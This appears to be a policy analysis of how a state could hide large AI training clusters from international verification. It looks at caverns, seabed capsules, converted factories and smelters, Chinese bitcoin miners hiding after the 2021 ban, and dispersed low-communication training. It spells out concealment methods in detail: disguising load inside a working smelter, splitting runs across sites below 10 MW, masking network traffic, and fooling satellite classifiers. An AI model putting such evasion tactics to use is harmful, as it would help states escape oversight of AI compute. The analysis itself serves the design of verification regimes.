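A cavity of 100,000 cubic metres, 100 metres down in rock of 2,700 kilograms per cubic metre, reduces gravity at the surface by about 1.8 millionths of a metre per second squared. A good portable instrument can detect a change about 36 times smaller. At a depth of 300 metres the signal is nine times weaker, and errors in correcting for the mountain's shape could hide it. The signal is far too weak to measure from a satellite 500 kilometres up. Ground-penetrating radar is less useful for deep caverns, because in most ground it reaches only a few metres to a few tens of metres. Electrical surveys reach deeper but need long lines of electrodes across the site.

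These surveys could help inspectors who already had access to a site, for instance to find an undeclared hall beside a declared one, but they can't be used to search a country from outside. In an old mine even the inspectors would find cavities everywhere, so they would do better to obtain the mine's plans and walk the tunnels. Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips is also most persuasive here, because the chips have to be recent even if the cavern is decades old.

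### On the seabed

An underwater data centre is a set of sealed steel capsules on the seabed, joined to the shore by power and data cables. It requires no digging and has abundant seawater for cooling. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a large AI model in one and whether anyone would notice.

Existing underwater data centres are tiny. Microsoft's Project Natick ran 864 servers on 240 kW off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Highlander, a Chinese company, has commercial capsules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai. The Shanghai site was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026 and has a planned capacity of 24 MW. Teague and colleagues assume 2 MW per capsule, more than anyone has verifiably achieved underwater. At that capacity, 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Supplying the power by submarine cable would be routine,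 and cooling would be easier than on land.

The main obstacle is maintenance. In current designs, nobody can repair anything until a ship lifts the whole capsule. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, but they were ordinary servers without AI chips. At the rate of unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about once every half hour. Instead of making repairs, an operator could install many spare chips and network links. Teague and colleagues think a rich state could manage this, but that it would be very expensive and take a long time.

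Satellites would probably not detect the site's heat, because of both the mixing described earlier and the limits of their sensors. HotSat-2 produces sharp thermal images but lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for water vapour in the air. Satellites that have both channels produce much coarser images. Heat might still show in a lake or a sheltered inlet, which rules out the places where secret construction would otherwise be easiest.

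Sound is slightly more promising for detection. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the cluster from about 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. The hum would not identify the source, since ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. Confirming that it came from a cluster would require a sonar survey of the seabed.

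Construction is much easier to watch. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and their shipyards are the most likely makers of large pressure-resistant capsules. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables. Satellites can monitor the yards and the ships. Each later repair would bring a crane vessel back to the same spot. A state could avoid some of this scrutiny by laying the cable before an agreement took effect or by passing off the work as commercial. China, for example, could point to Highlander's plan for 100 capsules off Hainan.

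The comparison with Lefdal supports Teague and colleagues' conclusion that a state would be more likely to hide its computers on land than on the seabed. A mine beside deep water offers nearly the same cooling, and a technician can reach a broken cable on foot.

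## AI computing in converted factories

A state with no suitable mine can still avoid most construction by moving its computers into an existing factory. Iraq and Syria put up new buildings for their disguised nuclear plants, but AI chips need little more than a strong floor, power and cooling. The best-documented conversion is Colossus 1, the first data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It was not hidden, so we can compare the city utility's public statements with aerial photographs taken by environmental groups.

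### 122 days in Memphis

The manufacturer Electrolux closed the factory in 2020, ten years after it was built. WREG, a local television station, gives its floor area as 750,000 square feet, or about 70,000 square metres. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's business association, xAI was looking in early March 2024 for a site that could be running by 1 June. Officials negotiated with the company in private, and the public learned of the project on 5 June after a few days of rumours. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first work on the site, a new road, to 24 April, six weeks earlier.

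NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, says construction took 122 days and training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived. If the 122 days ended when training began, the builders spent about 100 days on the building, power and cooling before any computers arrived. Epoch AI has estimated the site's later growth from satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Date | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Changes outside |
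|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | 0 | New road |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | Gas turbines, first installed in June |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | Second substation under construction |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | New 150 MW substation and batteries in use since May |
| 17 September 2025 | 209,000 | 268 MW | Cooling towers replacing chillers; third substation not yet connected |
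| 11 February 2026 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Only cooling towers left; third substation connected |

The dip in September 2025 probably does not mean that xAI removed chips, because the site's cooling equipment was being changed and Epoch AI's estimate depends partly on how much cooling is visible. Anthropic, another AI company, agreed in May 2026 to rent the whole site and gave its size as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. These figures roughly match Epoch AI's, but they are not a fully independent check because Epoch AI had already used xAI's statements.

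Starting with a finished shell removed the most visible stages of construction, so satellites recorded no land clearing, foundations or steel frame in 2024. Archived pictures of the factory's foundations could not have shown where the computer racks would go. The shell was also larger than a project of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs. At its peak, the site held about four H100-equivalents per square metre of the old factory, close to the five that Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies. At four per square metre, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take up 25,000 square metres and leave almost two-thirds of the building for a real production line.

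### What would not fit inside

The factory's electricity supply was far too small. In 2024 the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, planned to upgrade a nearby substation to 50 MW by August for $760,000, while xAI built a new 150 MW substation for 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the law required the utility to study each request before agreeing to it, so that a new customer would not endanger everyone else's supply.

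xAI did not wait for the new substation. Its first 100,000 chips needed 139 MW, and even if the smaller substation supplied its full 50 MW, at least 89 MW had to come from elsewhere. The company brought in gas turbines mounted on trailers. Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) gives 1 May 2025 as the date when the first phase had its full grid supply, eight months after Epoch AI's date for the first 100,000 chips. By then xAI had also installed 150 MW of batteries to carry the computers through power cuts.

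An accurate count of the batteries can still give a poor estimate of capacity. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by the energy-project tracking company Cleanview, counts 119 Tesla battery units in a satellite image from May 2026 and puts their capacity at about 120 MW. It also lists 168 units with 324 MW for May 2025. That works out to about 1 MW per unit in 2026 and 1.9 MW in 2025, although the units look much the same from above. Estimates from cooling equipment are also rough. The Federation of American Scientists reports Epoch AI's range for the site as about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

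Water use would have been more informative to anyone who could read the meter. The utility expected the site to use about a million gallons a day, or 3.8 million litres. If all of it evaporated, it would remove:

3,800,000 × 2,450,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 108,000,000 watts

That is about 108 MW, clearly too much for an ordinary factory of this kind. But analysts with only citywide figures would struggle to notice the site's water or electricity use. A million gallons is about 0.3% of the utility's record daily water demand, and 150 MW is 5% of its normal summer peak for electricity.

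### Thirty-five turbines

Residents noticed the turbines before any satellite analyst reported them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which led the campaign against the turbines, says in its timeline *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* that the county had no permits on file in August 2024. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025 and received it that July. The Federation of American Scientists dates an offer of permits to 2024, but the law center had requested the county's records and is probably the better source here.

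The group arranged a flight over the site and on 9 April 2025 published photographs showing 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, replied that only 15 were on and the others were in storage. Ordinary photographs could not settle this, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one. On 24 April the group released thermal images from another flight. PC Gamer's *Musk's Colossus data center for Grok* reports that 33 of the turbines were giving off a lot of heat.

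Opponents of the project commissioned the images, which record a single moment some days after the mayor spoke. But for both accounts to be true, xAI would have had to start 18 stored turbines in those few days. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes thermal drone footage from late January 2026 of turbines running without a permit in Southaven, Mississippi, where they power xAI's second Memphis data centre.

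Later satellite images confirmed that xAI had removed most of the turbines at Colossus 1. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 remaining in October 2025, as did Cleanview in May 2026.

A state with a hidden facility would not let campaigners fly over it. Analysts can count turbines in sharp satellite pictures without the state's permission, and thermal satellites might show which ones are running. Turbine exhaust is several hundred degrees Celsius, much hotter than the chillers in SatVu's image of Rockdale, but nobody seems to have published a test of thermal satellites on turbines.

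Running a data centre on its own turbines also produces far more heat than taking power from the grid. A small gas turbine turns about 35% of its fuel's energy into electricity. Supplying 150 MW therefore takes:

150 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 430 MW of fuel

About 280 MW of heat leaves in the exhaust, and the computers release the other 150 MW. The exhaust also contains nitrogen dioxide, which some satellites can measure. The Southern Environmental Law Center cites a study of NASA data that found a 3% rise in the gas after xAI arrived. Weather and traffic can easily change pollution by that much, so the rise would not lead anyone to an unknown site.

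For its second data centre, xAI put turbines at a former power station in Southaven and sent the electricity across the state line to a converted warehouse. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have wanted faster approval. The same arrangement would help someone hiding a data centre, because the turbines would look like a power station and the warehouse would have no generators beside it. But the turbines are hard to hide. Scientific American describes metal stacks rising above a fence covered in black fabric, and noise that a $7 million sound wall does little to reduce.

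Satellite images also showed more turbines at Southaven than people on the ground had reported. Campaigners believed there were 33 when they sued in April 2026, and the state regulator then put the number at 46. Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. xAI was still adding turbines that spring, so the earlier counts may have been right at the time.

### Cooling towers on large and small buildings

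A state could avoid the turbines by choosing a building with enough grid power, but it would still have to explain the cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten use an American government survey to show that this would be easier with a large building. Of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Large hospitals, hotels and offices need a lot of air conditioning, and evaporating water is an efficient way to provide it at that scale. Small buildings usually use packaged air conditioners.

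Suppose that every data centre of 10 MW or more has a cooling tower. Seeing one then multiplies the odds that a building is a data centre by about:

- **On a smaller building:** 1 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 33
- **On a larger building:** 1 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 2.3

If one building in 10,000 were a hidden facility, a search for cooling towers would turn up about 300 buildings for each hidden facility among smaller buildings, and about 4,300 among larger ones. Inspectors could perhaps check 300 buildings if the agreement allowed short-notice visits, but they could hardly check 4,300.

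These odds are only a starting point, because towers differ in size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10 MW site would have tall arrays of cooling towers on the ground, while many commercial buildings have small units on the roof. Such an array would look odd beside the small building these computers need, but much less odd beside a factory ten times as large. The survey does not cover factories, but many large chemical plants and steelworks have rows of cooling towers for their normal work.

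Automated searches would have the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. This suggests that software can find data centres that look like data centres, but it is much weaker evidence that software can find disguised ones. A high detection rate is also of little use if the software flags thousands of factories as well.

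### Smelters, steelworks and chemical plants

A heavy industrial plant offers better cover than an appliance factory because it already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but the load could belong to a smelter, paper mill, chip factory or chemical plant. Fewer industrial sites draw 150 MW, though there are still many worldwide. The table compares them using typical industrial figures.

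| Site | What 150 MW can run | Load over a day | Heat release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | About 94,000 tonnes of metal a year | Almost flat | Roughly half the electricity, mostly as hot air from roof vents |
| Steelworks with an electric arc furnace | One large furnace | Full power for most of an hour, then a pause for refilling | Exhaust gas, cooling water and hot steel |
| Chlorine plant | About 530,000 tonnes a year | Almost flat | Roughly a third of the electricity, mostly through cooling water |
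| AI data centre | 100,000 H100s | Almost flat | Nearly all the electricity, through water or air |

Among factories, aluminium smelters have the most suitable power supply. They make metal by passing a current through steel pots of molten salt, which freezes if the power fails for more than a few hours. Smelters therefore run day and night and usually connect directly to the high-voltage grid through their own substations. A builder could reuse the lines and much of the substation, but would need different equipment between the substation and the computers, because the pots run on direct current.

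The match is worse for heat. Much of a smelter's electricity drives the chemical reaction that separates aluminium from oxygen, and that energy leaves the plant in the metal. A data centre using the same 150 MW would release about twice as much heat. It would also need cooling towers or a water outlet, whereas a smelter releases hot air through vents along its roof. A chlorine plant normally releases less heat, but extra cooling towers there would not be surprising.

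A steelworks' power demand is a poor match for a data centre's steady load. When an arc furnace stops for refilling, its demand falls almost to zero. With a 150 MW data centre on the same connection, the total would never fall below about 150 MW. This would be obvious in minute-by-minute records, though not in a monthly bill. The state could make the computers' demand look less steady by running them on batteries during each pause of ten or fifteen minutes, but doing this hour after hour would wear the batteries out quickly.

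Alcoa shut one of its two smelters in Massena, in northern New York, in 2014 and kept the other open. Four years later, the company Coinmint began mining bitcoin in the closed plant. Nobody hid the conversion, so it shows only that computers can take over a smelter's buildings and power supply, not that satellites would miss the change.

If a state secretly replaced an aluminium smelter with computers, the lack of raw material deliveries would reveal the change. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 1.9 tonnes of alumina, a powder refined from ore. A plant making 94,000 tonnes of metal a year therefore needs about 180,000 tonnes of alumina, or roughly eight 60-tonne railway wagons a day. An analyst could notice that the wagons had stopped, the roof vents had gone cold and no metal was leaving, while the substation still appeared to be live. The state could fake the deliveries, but would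 have to continue for as long as the data centre ran. It would be simpler to announce the closure and claim a new use for the site, such as battery storage or a warehouse, but the remaining power use would then be harder to explain.

The state would be much safer from detection if it kept production going. An aluminium smelter making 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 800 MW. Shutting 19% of its pots would free 150 MW for computers without changing its total electricity use. Trains would still come, with about a fifth less cargo. Thermal images might show that part of one building had cooled. But smelters also shut pots for ordinary reasons, such as low metal prices or expensive electricity, so an analyst would need another reason to ask where the electricity was going.

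### Is an ordinary building the easiest route?

The Memphis conversion partly supports Teague and colleagues' view that an ordinary building is the easiest disguise, because preparing the factory took months rather than years. But the existing power supply was too small, and the builder installed so much equipment outside that the conversion was no longer discreet. For a state trying to hide a data centre, a building's substation therefore matters more than its floor area.

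Converting a smelter would also weaken one of Koopmanschap and Barten's proposals for detection. They suggest checking satellite pictures against electricity records, because a data centre that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. The two kinds of evidence are independent if the state picks a building without regard to its power supply, but both fail at a smelter because its appearance and electricity use are what an analyst expects.

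Power records are also of limited use to outsiders. In Memphis, the utility's engineers, the city council and the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which supplies the region's electricity, all had to deal with xAI's requests for power. A state that owns its utility could keep such requests secret. The agreement would need to give inspectors access to detailed records, and inspectors would have to check these against their own meters because the state could alter them.

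Deliveries would be a small problem in comparison. A 150 MW site would need 150 lorryloads of racks. Even if they all arrived within 19 days, that would be about eight a day, and a working factory may receive many more. Large transformers are more noticeable because they can weigh over 100 tonnes and need special trailers. A smelter already has most of the transformers it would need, but an appliance factory does not.

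Staff are a more serious risk, especially if the factory keeps producing. A data centre needs few people. xAI was advertising only seven jobs in Memphis when WREG reported on the project in 2024. An empty factory could employ a small, carefully chosen team, although a nearly empty car park might look strange beside a plant supposedly in full production. A working smelter has hundreds of employees, who would see part of the plant shut down, new pipes go in and strangers arrive with computers. The state could tell them that the computers were mining bitcoin, as Coinmint's do in Massena, and few of them could tell whether this was true.

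## Many small sites: bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners have also tested dispersion, the last of the four ways to hide a data centre. After China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, many miners split their machines among small sites and kept operating. Like AI servers, mining machines run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which are the similarities that matter most for concealment. They can't train AI models, since their chips perform only one kind of calculation.

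Each mining machine guesses numbers, and the owner of the first machine to find one that satisfies the network's rule earns new bitcoins. The hashrate is the number of guesses per second. Miners measure a country's total in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Most miners join a pool, a service that combines the guesses of many machines and shares out the winnings.

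### A share that fell to zero and came back

China's share of the world's hashrate was already falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021 (Rauchs, *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, 2021). The crackdown began in May. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the share at zero for July and August, then 22.29% for September.

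The Cambridge figures come from the pools, which can see the internet address of each mine that connects to them. According to the Cambridge centre's methodology, three or four pools with about a third of the world's hashrate convert these addresses into totals for each country. The centre then assumes that the rest is distributed the same way.

A miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay appears to be wherever the relay is. The Cambridge data placed 3.06% of the world's hashrate in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either country. Miners normally have a reason to avoid distant relays, because a winning guess that arrives late may earn nothing. After the ban, many Chinese miners had a stronger reason to use them, which was to hide that they were mining in China.

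So neither the fall to zero nor the sudden return is believable as it stands. The centre doubts that miners could have found or built enough untraceable sites for 30.47 EH/s in a month. It thinks many probably kept mining through the summer behind foreign relays, then switched to Chinese ones as they grew more confident. In December 2021, sources told CNBC that up to 20% of the world's miners were still in China, when the latest Cambridge figure was still zero.

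But many machines did stop. Anyone can estimate the network's total hashrate from how quickly it finds winning numbers, and relaying traffic through other addresses doesn't affect that estimate. The total fell by around 70%, to 57.47 EH/s on 27 June 2021, and took until December to recover to about 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban. The June figure is noisy because it covers a single day. If China had 46% of a network of 150 to 190 EH/s that spring, the September figure implies that roughly 35 to 45% of its mining was running. Even on the best machines of 2021, which used about 30 joules per trillion guesses, that would have taken about 900 MW.

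Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, the data service of the mining company Luxor. Hashrate Index combines pool data, machine sales and data from the software that miners install (*Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026), so its figures are only roughly comparable with Cambridge's. The last two rows below are from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Hashrate Index, 2025; Philpot, 2026).

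| Date | China's share of world hashrate |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

China is still the third-largest mining country, with about 115 EH/s. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average for today's machines, this takes about 2,300 MW, as much as 15 data centres of 150 MW. Philpot attributes the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, in the north-west. Low bitcoin prices have also driven miners out of business everywhere, but China's hashrate fell by about 21% between the last two rows of the table, while the whole network's fell by about 9%. Enforcement may explain some of the difference.

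### Dams, factories and universities

The largest companies moved abroad. Medium-sized miners suffered most, according to CNBC's sources, because their electricity use was easy to pick out and the price of used machines had collapsed. Small miners had the best chance of staying hidden.

One of them, whom CNBC calls Ben, had 1,000 machines on grid power, scattered around the country wherever friends with industrial power lines could spare electricity. Another 5,000 ran on hydropower in Sichuan, a province with thousands of dams, many of them too small or remote to be on the main grid. Ben had two sites there, of 12 and 8 MW, and had leased an entire power plant at one of them. By then, Ben said, anything over 1 MW in one place counted as sizeable. Another miner described friends working in chunks of up to 20 MW.

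Other miners went where electricity was cheap or someone else paid for it. The Block reported that small operators were making deals with factories, and that some mined other cryptocurrencies at home on graphics processors. Bloomberg (2021) reported that investigators had found hundreds of miners using power at state-owned companies, government agencies and universities.

Miners could also hide in data centres. In June 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission ordered the city's data-centre operators to search their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine. Penalties for breaking the pledge included higher electricity prices. Miners could still use the method elsewhere. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported that miners were taking advantage of cheap power and a data-centre boom in energy-rich provinces.

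### How the authorities found them

Stolen electricity is the easiest kind to notice because the utility supplies more than it bills for. In a Tianjin case, apparently from before the ban, the power company saw losses on one line rise to as much as 28%. South China Morning Post's *Tianjin police seize 600 bitcoin mining computers* reports that someone had short-circuited the meter's junction box, so the machines' electricity went unbilled. If a miner pays for electricity, the utility has to notice an odd pattern of use instead.

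Network traffic exposed far more miners, because their machines have to contact a pool. In October 2021 the communications regulator in Jiangsu, a coastal province, identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining. Forkast's *China’s Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining* gives their electricity use as 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day:

260,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 10,800 kW

This is 10.8 MW in all, or about 2.4 kW per address, less than a single modern mining machine uses. The search was very good at finding small users, but it found only about 1% of the 900 MW that China's miners must have been using. Inner Mongolia closed much larger mines. Huanqiu reports that the region closed 45 projects in the first nine months of 2021, saving 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year in theory, which works out to about 17 MW per project. Many of these mines had probably been operating openly, so officials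 may not have had to search for them.

In Zhejiang, another coastal province, officials screened 4,699 addresses and then inspected sites. According to Forkast, 34 state-owned organisations were mining deliberately, while malicious software was mining on the computers of another 32 without their knowledge. Only a visit could distinguish these false alarms from deliberate mining. A state could not blame malicious software for a 10 MW hall of AI chips, but it might blame a rogue company or a dishonest tenant.

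Miners learned to disguise their traffic. Some mining pools supplied software that made it look like ordinary web browsing, or a server that made thousands of machines look like five. Officials still noticed Ben's suspicious activity and telephoned the power plant to ask about it. The plant's owner covered for him. Ben switched off his machines for a few days, hid the traffic better and started again.

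The Chinese government controlled the grid and the telephone companies, could send police into any building and could punish anyone who lied. Even with these powers, and with no need to rely on satellites, it left a large illegal mining industry running. A foreign verifier would have none of these powers, and the local police would be protecting the sites.

The miners' survival also depended on how hard officials tried to stop them. Some of the miners worked for the state, and owners of small dams profited from selling them power. Earlier crackdowns had faded, so many miners expected this one to fade too. A more determined verifier might do better than this record suggests, even with fewer powers. Venezuela may be a closer match for a state that cheats. It reaffirmed a total mining ban in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that its hashrate rose by about 20% in a quarter. Philpot also cites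 an analyst who thinks most of the mining is state-run and uses power the national grid cannot absorb.

### Splitting a training run

Baker and colleagues include "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" among what verifiers must rule out. Whether such a collection can do the work of one large data centre depends on how often its parts have to communicate. Bitcoin mining is the easiest work to split up this way because no guess depends on any other. The machines need only occasional instructions and send back very short answers.

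Unlike bitcoin mining, ordinary AI training requires frequent communication between chips. A model consists of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At each step, groups of chips process different pieces of text and calculate how the parameters should change. They then average their results, and no group can start the next step until it has the average. Very fast cables make this practical inside one building.

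Low-communication training lets sites exchange updates much less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for hundreds of steps. The sites then share their parameter changes, average them and continue from the same point. Eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. Those models had at most 400 million parameters, but later experiments extended the method to 10 billion.

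The company Prime Intellect used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. A much larger run produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its developers called it the largest run of this kind when they described it in March 2026. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was:

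6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Training Covenant-72B took about half the computation allowed by the lowest outright limit on a training run among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. But 100,000 H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would do the same computation in about 3.3 hours. Covenant-72B relied on participants who joined over the internet, so its size partly reflects how many chips they could contribute. A state would have more chips and could choose its own network. Google had already trained its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023, using ordinary training methods and its own very fast links.

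### Ten sites of 10 MW

Suppose a state splits a training run among ten hidden facilities of 10 MW each. At 1.5 kW per chip, each facility holds about 6,700 H100s. The model has 400 billion parameters, and each site takes 4 seconds to complete a step. At two bytes per parameter, one full update is 800 gigabytes. With ten sites, a standard method of averaging the updates requires each site to send 1.8 times that amount, or 1,440 gigabytes.

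- **Ordinary training**, with an exchange at every step: 1,440 × 8 ÷ 4 = 2,880 gigabits a second from each site.
- **An exchange every 500 steps**, or about every 33 minutes: 1,440 × 8 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 5.8 gigabits a second.
- **The same, with each number compressed from 16 bits to 4:** 5.8 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.4 gigabits a second.

The first would need about eight 400-gigabit fibre connections at every site. A single 10-gigabit connection, which a university or large hospital might have, could handle either of the others. If the computers stopped during each compressed exchange, they would wait 288 seconds after every 2,000 seconds of work and lose about 13% of their time. Power use would also drop at all ten sites at once every 38 minutes, a pattern that anyone with detailed grid records could find. A faster connection, or software that continued training during the exchange, would avoid most of the lost time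 and most of the drop in power use.

The most doubtful assumption is that the model would learn as well as it would in a single data centre. Infrequent exchanges and heavy compression can both waste some of the computing, so a state might need to train for longer or use more chips to get the same model. Nobody has published a test at this scale. There is also a limit to how small the sites can be. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a complete copy of this model needs at least 80 H100s, and in practice several times as many.

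Running a finished model is much easier to split across sites. Each copy can answer questions independently, and a compressed version of the same model fits on one server with eight H100s. A 10 MW site would hold about 830 such servers. If each produced 2,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token, the site would send only about 0.05 gigabits a second.

| Activity at a 10 MW site | Outgoing data (gigabits a second) |
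|---|---|
| Running a finished model | 0.05 |
| Bitcoin mining, scaled from the Jiangsu figures | 0.13 |
| Low-communication training, compressed | 1.4 |
| Low-communication training, uncompressed | 5.8 |
| Ordinary training | 2,880 |

The mining figure is rough. Jiangsu reported 136.77 megabits a second of traffic and a little over 0.01 EH/s of hashrate, but modern machines would need only about 0.3 MW to mine bitcoin at 0.01 EH/s. Most of the 10.8 MW may have gone to other cryptocurrencies, or the regulator's estimates may be poor.

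Some kinds of training also consist largely of running a model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and then learns from the attempts that succeeded. Small sites can generate the attempts while one larger site updates the model and sends out new copies. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model in roughly this way in 2025. An agreement that restricted only large training runs would also let a state run an existing model at hundreds of small sites without hiding them.

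Jiangsu's search method would not work well against any of these projects. Its regulator could look for traffic to known mining pools, but a state's AI sites would contact only each other or a private server. Their encrypted data would look much like a company's backups and would not have to leave the country.

### One exposure in twenty

Each site in a dispersed project is harder to recognise, especially below about 10 MW, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to become unreliable. But there are more sites to find. Take the 100,000 H100s from earlier, divided among twenty sites of 7.5 MW. If each site has a 5% chance of exposure, and the chances are independent, the probability that inspectors find at least one is:

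1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

| Chance of exposure per site | 5 sites | 20 sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a single 150 MW site has a 50% chance of exposure. Splitting it into twenty smaller sites reduces the chance that inspectors find anything only if each one has less than a 3.4% chance of exposure, about one-fifteenth that of the large site. The risk also accumulates over time. If each small site has a 5% chance of exposure per year, the chance that inspectors find at least one of the twenty within three years is about 95%.

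Some of the extra risk comes from the number of people involved. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five employees, so having two technicians on duty at each of twenty sites takes about 200 people, not counting guards and managers. A single large site would probably need far fewer, because its technicians could be shared across all the machines. The total number of racks stays the same. Each small site would hold about 75, which eight lorries could deliver. But the state has to buy and install twenty sets of transformers, cooling equipment and network connections.

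The 5% chances would probably not be independent. The same contractor might build several sites, the same engineer might repair them, and one official might keep a list of all twenty. The sites might also share a design, like the domes over China's missile silos. In the extreme case, where the only way to discover any site is a leak that exposes them all, the chance of any discovery is 5%, but inspectors then find all twenty. On average, they find one site whether or not the chances are independent. Shared weaknesses therefore make the project more likely to escape notice altogether, but also make a discovery more likely to end it.

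The damage from one discovery depends on what the state wants to protect. Low-communication training can continue after a site drops out, so a state that lost one of twenty sites might lose only 5% of its computing. The political damage could be much greater, because a single confirmed site would show that the state had broken the agreement. In China, a raid on one mine did not implicate the thousands of people running others, and the industry could lose mines every month while keeping its share of the network. That share is evidence of how much computing can survive a search, but not of how likely a state is to keep every site secret.

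A state could limit the damage from a discovery by using different builders for each site and telling the staff nothing about the other sites. This would work best for running finished models, since those sites need no contact with each other. Sites that train a model together have to exchange data for months, and inspectors who entered one could search its network equipment for the addresses of the others. Relays could hide the addresses, as they did for the miners, but the people running them would have to know where the data was going.

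## How large a hidden AI project could be: the published estimates

Splitting a project among many sites reduces the heat at each one but not the total number of chips. The largest project a state could hide therefore depends on how big a site can be before someone recognises it, and on how many chips the state can get without anyone noticing they are missing. Published estimates range from 10,000 H100-equivalents at a single site to a few million across a whole country.

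### What the classifier missed

Koopmanschap and Barten take their 10 MW limit for satellite detection from Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four below it. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the two smallest was a university's computer cluster.

These results suggest that the smallest site the classifier can reliably detect is somewhere above 3.2 MW, but not necessarily 10 MW, because the sample had no sites in between. A dispersed project of twenty 7.5 MW sites would fall inside this gap. With only four misses in the sample, the classifier may still find some small sites, since one that normally found half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. It may also miss some large sites despite its perfect score on them, since software that missed one in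 twenty would have a 36% chance of finding all of them in a sample of 20. A state could also try to fool the software. Researchers have stopped object-recognition programs from spotting cars in aerial photographs by laying printed patterns on or around the cars.

In November 2025, Epoch AI's map of AI data centres covered about 15% of the AI computing that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The estimate of 46% in December 2026 is about three times as high. The map concentrates on the largest sites and includes planned ones only after construction has started. Much of the missing half may be in ordinary data centres too small for the map, so it is not necessarily hard to find.

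According to an entry on the map quoted by 404 Media, 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips are operating at one site. That conclusion is based partly on turbines that looked connected and partly on Elon Musk's tweets. The owner of a hidden facility would not post about it publicly.

### Ten thousand chips or a hundred thousand

Koopmanschap and Barten examine the size at which each enforcement method stops working. They conclude that searches can mostly detect undeclared facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. If a state is hiding them, searches cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though Koopmanschap and Barten consider a site of 100,000 difficult to conceal.

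Below 10,000, the cooling equipment starts to look ordinary. A site of 1,000 usually has air-cooled chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket. A site of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with a few air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records likewise become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. This is probably too low, because it misses many Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. An inspectorate could check that many. But there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest of these.

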